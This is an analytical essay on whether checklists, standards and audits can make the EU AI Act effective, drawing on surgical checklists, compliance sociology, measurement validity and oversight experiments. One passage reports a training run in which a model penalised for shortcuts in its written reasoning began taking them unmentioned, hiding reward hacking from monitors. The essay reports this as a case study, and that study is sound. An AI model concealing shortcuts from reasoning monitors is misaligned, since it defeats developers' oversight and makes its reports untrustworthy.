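The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff knew that researchers were studying their hospitals, and people often work more carefully when observed (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having a researcher in the operating room made no difference to the results, but staff could have been more careful throughout the study. Publication bias is another possible explanation. Among the thousands of hospitals that adopted the list, some would have improved by chance, and journals are more likely to publish results from those hospitals.

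Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 60% went home the same day. That can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital didn't change significantly either, going from 1.71% to 1.58%. At the four rich-country sites in the earlier eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which wasn't significant on its own. The two studies' findings on deaths in rich countries therefore differ less than their headline results suggest. Their findings on complications still differ, although Ontario's came from administrative records, which are less reliable for complications than the earlier study's checks of patients' charts.

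In the 2009 study, one hospital in a poorer country raised the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time from 30% to 96% after adopting the checklist, and its rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier research had already shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent such infections, so the checklist very likely caused some of the drop. At a hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain that decline.

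Later reviews are less enthusiastic than the early ones. In 2013, *Surgical checklists* called evaluations of the WHO checklist "overwhelmingly positive" but warned that hospitals sometimes used it poorly. A 2016 review of 25 studies states its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. It includes a US study by Tillman and colleagues (2013), which combined the checklist with team training and coaching. The infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall death rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 1.0%. Training may be necessary, but it doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

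The 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) were all before-and-after comparisons or other observational studies, so they can't fully separate the effect of a checklist from other changes in the hospital at the time. Overall, there is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications where staff often miss important steps, but much weaker evidence that ordering every hospital to adopt it will save many lives.

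### Three conditions for a useful list

The surgical studies, and the safeguards that supporters of checklists ask for, suggest that a list reduces harm when:

- its items cause the outcome that people care about;
- people carry the items out;
- someone revises the list when circumstances change.

Antibiotics meet the requirement about causes because doctors knew they prevented infections before anyone put them on the list. No such evidence supports the CV company's test for career breaks, and the company could pass it for years without learning whether hiring had become fairer. The basic controls in Cyber Essentials, a British security scheme, are a better candidate because they block common methods of attack. *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* (2009), the Harvard School of Public Health's press release on the eight-hospital study, says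 that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world".

Checking that people carry out the items is harder than it looks. A nurse can tick a box to show that the team discussed the patient's risks even if the surgeon wasn't listening. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* (2023) describes a tool for rating how teams behave as they go through the surgical list, so a hospital can assess more than the number of ticks. Software can make sure that a company never skips an automated test, but it can't make a reviewer pay attention. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for independent assurance that safety standards "are effective and being followed", which would require auditors to check whether the standards work as well as whether developers follow them.

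How often a list needs revision depends on its subject. Surgeons will always have to confirm that they have the right patient, but a list of known attacks on a language model may be out of date within months. ARI wants developers to tell the government confidentially how far they have automated their own research, so that the people who review the standards don't miss important advances. At the CV company, revision would mean giving someone the time to look for groups missing from the 1,000 test pairs, such as applicants with foreign degrees, and the authority to add them.

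## The case that organisations reshape the law as they implement it

If an applicant with a foreign degree sues the employer that rejected her, the employer's lawyer will probably tell the judge that the CV software passed its bias test, that a named manager handles complaints and that every recruiter has taken a course on fair hiring. None of this explains why she didn't get an interview, but a judge with little other evidence may give it a lot of weight. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that when judges do this often enough, employers end up deciding what the law requires of them, a process she called legal endogeneity.

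### How a company's procedures become the law

Edelman (2016) set out the theory in *Working Law*, a book about Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. She wanted to know why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after Congress passed the Act. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has since applied her ideas to privacy. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes six stages:

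1. The legislature passes an ambiguous law. Title VII doesn't define discrimination or tell courts how to recognise it.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers interpret the law for the employer. They tend to present it as a risk of lawsuits, so the employer's aim becomes to avoid being sued.
3. They create visible structures, such as written policies, diversity offices and complaints procedures. Other employers copy them.
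4. The employer starts to apply the law through these structures, which Edelman called managerialisation. An employee with a complaint takes it to the diversity office, where company staff decide whether the law covers it.
5. The employer uses the structures to resist claims. Some employees give up, and the cases that reach court turn into arguments about procedures.
6. Judges accept the structures as a sign that the employer obeyed the law.

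Judges gradually give more weight to an employer's complaints procedure. At first they only mention that it exists. Later they count it as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate, and eventually some treat its existence as sufficient proof.

Two Supreme Court decisions encouraged this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the court held that a grievance procedure alone didn't protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) turned that suggestion into a formal defence for employers who can show that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. An employer whose review board rejects every complaint shouldn't qualify. But the employer can easily show a judge its written policy, while an employee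 may struggle to find out how the board treated other complainants.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, and were especially likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout.

This is good evidence that judges came to rely on the structures, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to, since an employer with a working complaints procedure may well discriminate less. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managerialisation isn't always detrimental, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) considers when symbolic structures might be effective.

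### Whether the AI Act fits the theory

*Let's Talk* (2019) applies Edelman's work to financial regulation. The essay identifies three conditions that she thought favoured symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of its results, and intermediaries who interpret it.

The AI Act is ambiguous when it asks for "appropriate" accuracy or an "acceptable" remaining risk. It also contains many procedural duties, such as keeping a technical file. Waldman notes that Edelman worried about this combination as well as about vagueness alone. A company can complete the procedures and point to them when someone asks whether it has met the vaguer duties. Harmonised standards may remove some of the ambiguity, at least for providers that follow them.

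The Act is more demanding than Title VII about measuring results, because providers have to test their systems against thresholds set in advance. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, and the Act sets no target for the outcomes that matter most to applicants, such as how many good candidates the software wrongly rejects.

Lawyers, consultants, standards committees and vendors of ready-made mappings all interpret the Act for companies. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to question an interpretation may be an authority investigating a complaint.

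American judges drifted into deference case by case, whereas EU legislators openly wrote it into the AI Act as the presumption of conformity. The Commission's review of each standard is a real safeguard, but the presumption will apply before anyone knows whether the controls in the standard reduce harm. The Texas defence for companies that follow a recognised framework is closer to *Faragher*, because both reward a company for having the right procedures. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet, so nobody knows how far European judges will look beyond a company's paperwork.

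### Privacy programmes and audits

Waldman argues that privacy law is going through the same process. His evidence includes interviews with engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and vendors, as well as product demonstrations and industry webinars. The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", but an engineer can't tell from those words what to build. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, expects companies to give "adequate" notice of how they use data. The agency averages about ten privacy cases a year, so a company's own interpretation of "adequate" may stand for years before a regulator examines it.

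Waldman's point about the word "risk" is especially relevant to AI. The GDPR covers risks to the people whose data a company holds. But a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, "like the risk of a fine or lawsuits". An impact assessment that should identify harm to individuals can then end up protecting the company.

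The same could happen to Article 9 of the AI Act. The CV company would probably record the risk to people with career breaks, because they might have a claim for sex discrimination. It might never record that the software marks down people who write in a plain style, because they would find it much harder to sue.

Waldman objects to compliance structures that do little to protect privacy, not to every checklist or risk programme. Privacy staff and lawyers at three large American technology companies told him that checklists "help people in their jobs simplify responsibilities", and the threat of a fine of 4% of worldwide revenue can persuade executives to listen to their privacy officer. Privacy policies are his clearest example of a structure that does little. Many laws require them, and companies publish them, but the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor estimated that an average user would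 need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website she visited. Waldman's interviews show how people in the industry think about compliance, but not whether companies that rely on checklists protect privacy less well than those that don't.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power explained why auditors may not notice when a structure is empty. Checking every transaction in a large organisation would cost too much, so financial auditors came to rely on examining the organisation's own system of controls. As auditing spread to hospitals, universities and other services, auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for managing quality, and spent less time on the quality of the work itself.

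Power described two ways an audit can go wrong. A company may set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before, or the audit may make everyone's work worse because staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record. Both problems can arise in ISO/IEC 42001 certification and in audits based on EN 18286, since these standards are about management systems.

### When vague duties improve practice

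Berkeley researchers Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan came to a much more favourable view of vague duties. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. They found a growing emphasis on whether a company's use of data would violate its customers' expectations, whereas the earlier debate had mostly been about procedures such as notice and consent.

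*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) then used interviews and questionnaires to compare these companies with firms in Germany, France and Spain. The leading American and German firms had senior privacy officers with access to top management. They also placed privacy specialists in business units, where the specialists could influence a product before engineers had settled its design. Spanish firms mostly left privacy to a central legal team, French firms gave it uneven attention, and both concentrated on formal reporting requirements.

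Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference partly to how each country regulated. French and Spanish firms faced detailed registration requirements and largely left it to the regulator to interpret the law. American and German firms had to work out more of what the law required themselves, so they needed their own experts. Bamberger and Mulligan suggest that practice changed "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity". They use Edelman's word, managerialisation, for a change they regard as promising, in which privacy becomes part of running the business instead of a legal check at the end.

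German privacy officers were confident that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer who knew all four countries urged caution in comparing them, because he thought the officers meant different things by "compliance". In his view, the Germans meant running a compliance programme, while the French and Spanish relied more on completing formalities.

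Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that they didn't set out to measure how well any company or country protected privacy, which is an important gap in their study. They relied heavily on privacy officers, who had reasons to describe their own work favourably. Edelman could reply that a senior privacy officer's post is the kind of structure that impresses outsiders.

Ambiguity was only one of the causes. German law protected the independence and job security of data protection officers, and works councils, which represent employees, also put pressure on companies. American firms faced campaigners, an active FTC and laws requiring them to disclose data breaches. Vague duties probably work best where someone inside the company has real authority and people outside keep questioning its decisions. Without that pressure, a company can choose the cheapest interpretation. The AI Act doesn't require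 providers to appoint an officer with the protections German law gave data protection officers.

### Who writes the AI standards

The employers Edelman studied needed decades to get judges to accept their interpretations of the law. With AI, companies can help write the official interpretation before the high-risk duties apply by sending experts to JTC 21, the committee that drafts the European standards.

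Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members there in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, 55% in total, while only 9% came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four representatives each, and Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations.

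Large companies can also argue for the same position in several national committees at once. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained membership information for three countries, and experts representing corporate interests made up 50% of members in the UK, 56% in France and 58% in the Netherlands. Some interviewees described experts who seemed independent and supported the same point, but turned out to work for the same large technology companies.

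Critics are especially worried about technical committees making judgements about rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. For instance, a standard might allow bias in no more than 20 of every 1,000 test pairs. The experts who chose that number would decide how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, in meetings whose minutes the public can't read.

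The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepts that industry has a majority on the committee, but calls this a "functional feature" of technical standards, which need industry's knowledge. It puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the campaigners' percentages are based on an incomplete list. It also points out that consumer, trade union and equality organisations take part, some with EU funding, and that anyone can apply to join through a national standards body. CEN and CENELEC describe their process as "transparent, inclusive and consensus-based". But a small charity may not be able to spare someone for years of meetings.

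Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In its reply, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes, and that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it, but the Commission can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. A pass mark for bias is both a technical figure and a judgement about fairness, so this limit could matter a great deal. According to the case record published with the Commission's reply, the ombudswoman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration.

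*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warns instead that tighter political control by the EU over the standards bodies could damage a successful system.

Counting the committee's members shows who takes part, but not whose proposals end up in the text. Corporate Europe Observatory says that large technology companies have promoted international standards that often conflict with the AI Act. On quality management, at least, the committee wrote its own standard, EN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The standards on risk management and logging will be a better test of industry's influence, because standards that let providers set every threshold would suit many companies.

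### A start-up works through the AI Act

Much less research exists on the engineers who receive the resulting tickets. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up that makes software to train and support industrial workers, with about ten people in development and related roles. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but no high-risk products, and its managers wanted to prepare in case it later had some. Jarvers is also the company's AI governance officer.

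Jarvers drew 14 requirements from the Act and adapted them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them, the most time management would pay for. They split into three groups, wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, and suggested what else it could do. Everyone then agreed where to place each suggestion on a chart of impact against effort.

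Logging scored well because the engineers already wanted a better way to investigate faults. They had relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. After installing a logging tool, one engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened."

Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management were all in the chart's low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers thought documentation had negligible value beyond compliance. They already looked for risks while testing and reviewing code, and saw the formal process as something for auditors. They couldn't tell which data governance duties applied to a company that builds on other firms' models.

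Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks:

| Requirement | What the company did | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Installed a tool that records each step of the AI's work | 32 hours | Engineers use it to trace faults; it meets Article 12 only in part |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | 2 hours | The company judged these sufficient and recorded its reasons |
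| Technical documentation | Interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system | 8 hours | Covers part of what the Act requires |

Even the popular task competed for time. When the installation ran into trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a delay could have made the company miss a customer's deadline. In the survey after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources. Some had still become more positive about AI governance, and one wrote that it now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

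The study covers a single company that had already chosen to prepare for the Act. Jarvers designed the workshop, helped run it and had a professional interest in its success. An outside facilitator took independent notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company, but participants put their names on survey forms that a colleague would read. Nobody knows whether their enthusiasm lasted beyond the first weeks. The company had no high-risk product, so it faced no legal penalty for putting off the unpopular requirements.

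Both sides of the debate can use these results. Edelman's supporters can point out that the company had a certificate for managing AI, yet its developers regarded formal risk management as paperwork. The Act is meant to make human oversight effective, but the company's first action on oversight was to document the existing design with screenshots and diagrams. Bamberger and Mulligan's supporters can reply that a governance officer inside the company took a loosely worded duty to the engineers, who turned it into a tool they now use. Defenders of checklists can add that a list of 14 requirements gave eight busy people somewhere to start.

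The low score for risk management needs careful interpretation because the people who gave it were judging its value to their product and their own work, and nobody present represented the workers who use the software. A similar group at the CV company might well score formal risk management just as low, even though it may be the only process that makes anyone ask about foreign degrees.

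## The case that key duties cannot be measured as written

Even if the CV company adds foreign degrees to its list of risks and honestly reports every test, it may not learn whether its software is accurate enough or whether recruiters oversee it effectively. Some critics of checklists see this mainly as a measurement problem. The AI Act's duties concern qualities that nobody can observe directly, so engineers have to measure something else, which may be a poor indicator of the quality the law requires.

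### Whether the number tracks the thing

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply ideas from the social sciences to computing. A construct is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as how good a teacher is. Researchers measure it through things they can observe, such as pupils' test results. Construct validity is how well the resulting number captures the construct, and reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably hadn't changed that much, so the score was unreliable.

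A number can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Some American health programmes give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use predictive models to choose them. Many of these models predict how much each patient's care will cost, as a substitute for need. But Black patients often have less access to care than equally ill white patients, so less money is spent on them. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose work Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Testing how well the model predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

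Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. The CV company wants to know whether its software finds suitable people, and it might measure accuracy by how often the software agrees with the recruiters who handled a set of past applications. The table applies the seven aspects to this measure.

| Aspect | Question | At the CV company |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the number look plausible? | A jump from 70% to 99% after a small update would be suspicious |
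| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | It treats all mistakes alike |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A second panel of recruiters could judge the same CVs |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | It may reward copying the first recruiters' prejudices |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Versions with higher scores should lead to better hires |
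| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to expect? | Software trained on irrelevant data should score badly |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Engineers may tune the software to the stored applications |

Validity is a matter of degree and, as Jacobs and Wallach put it, "not a yes/no box to be checked". This is awkward for compliance staff, who must answer each checklist item with a yes or a no. Automated accessibility scores for websites have the same problem.

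### When the number becomes a target

A good measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve the number for its own sake. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. American school districts, for example, used scores based on pupils' test results in decisions about funding and teachers' jobs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers had an incentive to "teach to the test".

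In October 2026, Google reported an example from AI training in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

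This was a training accident, not a test of compliance with any law. But an auditor who set a target for discussed shortcuts could push developers to train models in the same way. The CV company's 1,000 test pairs carry a similar risk. If the data scientist keeps adjusting the software until it passes, the software may learn to ignore career breaks when they are worded as in the test CVs, but still mark down applicants who describe theirs differently.

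### How poor software can pass an accuracy test

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. In this invented example, the CV company decides that 90% is appropriate. Experienced recruiters read 1,000 applications and judge 100 of the applicants suitable. The company then compares their judgements with the software's shortlist in what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Software shortlists | Software rejects | Total |
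|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 20 | 880 | 900 |

accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = (40 + 880) ÷ 1,000 = 92%

The software passes, although it has rejected 60 of the 100 suitable applicants. Most applicants are unsuitable, so most of its score comes from rejecting them. A program that rejected everybody would score 90% and pass too.

Checking accuracy separately for each group may not help. Suppose that 200 of the applicants have foreign degrees:

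| | Applicants | Suitable | Suitable and shortlisted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic degree | 800 | 80 | 38 (48%) | 92.5% |
| Foreign degree | 200 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 90% |

Both groups reach the pass mark, but a suitable applicant with a domestic degree is almost five times as likely to make the shortlist.

The company could set a second pass mark, for the share of suitable people that the software shortlists. To reach it, the software would probably have to shortlist more people, so recruiters would have more CVs to read. Somebody would need to decide how many extra CVs are worth reading to find one more good applicant, and they couldn't work that out from the word "appropriate".

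*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists accuracy among the things that standards and quality thresholds could settle. This is plausible where the right answers are known, but in recruitment they often aren't. The 100 "suitable" people in the example are only the ones a group of recruiters liked. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, records which candidates its recruiters contact and whether the candidates respond, but it doesn't know whom employers hire, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* Even hiring records wouldn't show how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

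Robustness is harder to define. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of it too, but also says that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults (quoted in Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024, *COMPL-AI Framework*). Under the first wording, a provider can stop once its system is robust enough, while the second suggests that it should keep improving the system for as long as it can.

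In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) point out further gaps for systems that generate text. Engineers can count the errors of software that sorts applicants into two groups, but a language model can give an unlimited range of answers and may answer the same question differently each time.

Paul and Nandy also describe a chatbot that gives credit advice and passes its assessment at launch. Three weeks later, the company updates the documents the chatbot consults, and the chatbot's rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the company doesn't carry one out because the model is the same. This illustrative example shows how a valid test result can go out of date without anyone changing the model.

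### A reviewer and an override button

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and override the system. At the CV company, the obvious controls are a page in the manual and a button that moves an applicant up the list. The provider can test the button, but it may never see whether or how recruiters use it, because they work for the provider's customers.

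*How to Test for Compliance* gives examples of possible checklist items: someone has told the overseer about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. The European standard on oversight may add detail. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) identifies it as prEN 18229-1, which will also cover logging and transparency.

Experiments suggest that people who can override an AI may rarely do so. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how racially biased the recommendations were. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations, but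 closely followed the AI's recommendations when they had them, whichever group it favoured. Even when the bias was severe, they followed the AI about 90% of the time, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

Every participant was free to choose someone else, so an auditor could have ticked the box for human review. Training may help a little. Bias was 13% lower among participants who began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. But the hiring decisions were hypothetical, and recruiters who have to answer for their choices may look more carefully.

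Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in real recruitment. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, they divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. (New York's audits of hiring software use a similar figure, the impact ratio.)

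| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations: all contacts | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from searching further | 0.88 |

Recruiters corrected some of the AI's bias when they picked from its list, but the people they found by searching further were a more balanced group. A checklist item about reviewing and overriding recommendations would cover only how recruiters pick from the list. Giving them the time and tools to search beyond it may be at least as important.

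The study doesn't prove that AI and recruiters together are fairer than recruiters alone. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex also hides candidates' names and photos, and recruiters who can see a candidate's gender might behave differently. Kaya works for Jobindex. A ratio close to 1 also doesn't show that recruiters contacted the right women or men.

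Better AI may make oversight worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If the effect is common, a provider that improves its system's accuracy under Article 15 could weaken the oversight that Article 14 requires.

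Speed is another problem, because some AI agents act faster than a person can read a sentence. Paul and Nandy propose that the system wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, and that reviewers look at reversible actions afterwards and check a sample of the rest. Their seven automatic criteria for oversight include whether the system pauses when it should and whether there are enough reviewers for the queue, but none measures how many errors the reviewers catch.

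Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that calling a reviewer's decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, so a recruiter can't simply adopt the provider's statistical definition of fairness and has to consider EU discrimination law. Courts have so far relied less on statistics in applying that law than on context and judges' intuition, which an engineer can't easily turn into a pass mark.

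### What benchmarks cover

A provider that builds on a large language model can also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. COMPL-AI, a framework by Guldimann and colleagues, connects benchmarks to the Act. It starts from six ethical principles, such as transparency and human oversight, in one of the Act's recitals. The researchers collected the articles relevant to each principle, turned them into technical requirements for a model, and looked for benchmarks that tested those requirements. To test robustness, for example, they checked whether a model did worse on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when they added spelling mistakes or rephrased the questions.

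They found no adequate benchmark for several requirements:

| Requirement | What COMPL-AI measured in 2024 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Nothing | It depends on the whole system and its users, not only the model |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | Nothing | No clear technical definition |
| Explainability | Nothing | No rigorous way to explain a language model's answers |
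| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Covers only part of the requirement |
| Privacy | Whether the model reveals personal details from a public data set | Every model got full marks, because the test couldn't detect memorised data |
| Copyright | Whether the model repeats passages from popular books | Almost perfect scores; ignores other works |

Even when a benchmark exists, it may not suit a particular product. One of COMPL-AI's fairness tests checks whether a person's sex affects the model's judgement of their income. A good result would give the CV company little evidence about how the model ranks nurses.

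Averaging can hide these weaknesses. COMPL-AI weights each principle equally because the Act doesn't rank them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 overall, including a perfect 1.00 for privacy and data governance. Guldimann and colleagues themselves considered the benchmarks for that principle largely ineffective, and without it the model's average falls to 0.80.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since started to replace *COMPL-AI* benchmarks that became too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data. As of March 2026, *COMPL-AI* still listed no benchmark for human oversight, explainability, privacy or copyright.

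*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined a different part of the rules, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The study used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the code tells developers to evaluate. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Most tested the tendency to make things up, but often only incidentally. The study counted 88,648 MMLU questions in this category because it treated a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention. Such questions can't distinguish fabrication from a lack of knowledge.

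Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, which they list among those that OpenAI and Anthropic used, so their results don't show that dangerous capabilities go untested. Their count is also itself a measurement, and it relies on an AI model that agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to AI judges of this kind because their validity also needs checking. Coverage is uneven in simpler tools too. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that these checkers covered risk classification more consistently than robustness or cybersecurity.

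### The case for imperfect measures

Critics of bad measures usually rely on better ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with healthcare costs by comparing the model's predictions with patients' actual health. The CV company could ask a second panel of recruiters to read a sample of rejected applications, or ask employers how the people they hired are doing. Either check, though imperfect, might reveal that the software overlooks people with foreign degrees.

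Several measures are also harder to satisfy by accident than one. A program that rejects everyone can pass a test of overall accuracy, but it would fail a test that counts the suitable people it finds. A third measure, such as the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist, would stop the company from passing by shortlisting everyone.

Companies can test oversight in a similar way. *How to Test for Compliance* suggests having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they notice and correct errors. The CV company could plant 50 fictitious applications that the software wrongly ranks low, then count how many of them recruiters move up and how many correct rankings they overturn. If recruiters read only the top 30 applications, they won't find any of the 50, even if they have been trained on automation bias.

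Such tests cost much more than checking for a button. They require people who know how to run experiments, and the company may have to repeat the tests when the software or staff change. The paper's suggested compromise is to start with a checklist and test people's performance where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. This would suit small companies better, although a checklist is probably never enough to assess human review of CVs.

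Measuring bias also requires data that companies may have good reasons not to collect. Jobindex stopped asking new candidates for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer gender from first names. The method gave an answer for 94.5% of the people they tested it on and was rarely wrong, but inferring ethnicity or disability would be much harder. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias, which should help.

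People disagree about what some of the words mean, so better data won't settle every dispute. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that a score can't be fair in both senses when the groups' reoffending rates differ, unless it makes no mistakes.

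The same arithmetic applies to CVs. Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, with 100 suitable people in the first group and 40 in the second. The software shortlists 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists from each group are suitable. It therefore shortlists 20 of the 100 unsuitable people in the first group (20%), but only 8 of the 160 in the second (5%). The software treats the groups equally by the first two measures, but unsuitable applicants in the first group are four times as likely to be shortlisted as those in the second. The company has to decide which measure matters most.

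Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a decision about values, and object when developers hide it in mathematics that the people affected can't follow. But someone would still have to make the decision if the duty went unmeasured. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Paul and Nandy would require the company to state and justify each threshold in advance, which would at least let an applicant's lawyer challenge the number.

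## The case for requiring reasons or results instead of items

Some reformers want the law to require either a result, such as a minimum shortlisting rate for good applicants with foreign degrees, or a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough. The company would then choose its own controls instead of following a prescribed set.

### Rules about results and rules about planning

The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the main options in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe the equipment or method a firm uses, much as a checklist of controls does. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and follow it.

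For CV software, the rules might read like this:

- Prescribed method: "Hide the name of the applicant's university before scoring the CV."
- Performance: "Shortlist suitable applicants with foreign degrees at no less than 90% of the rate for other suitable applicants."
- Management: "Find out which groups the software treats unfairly, plan how to correct this, and keep records of what you did."

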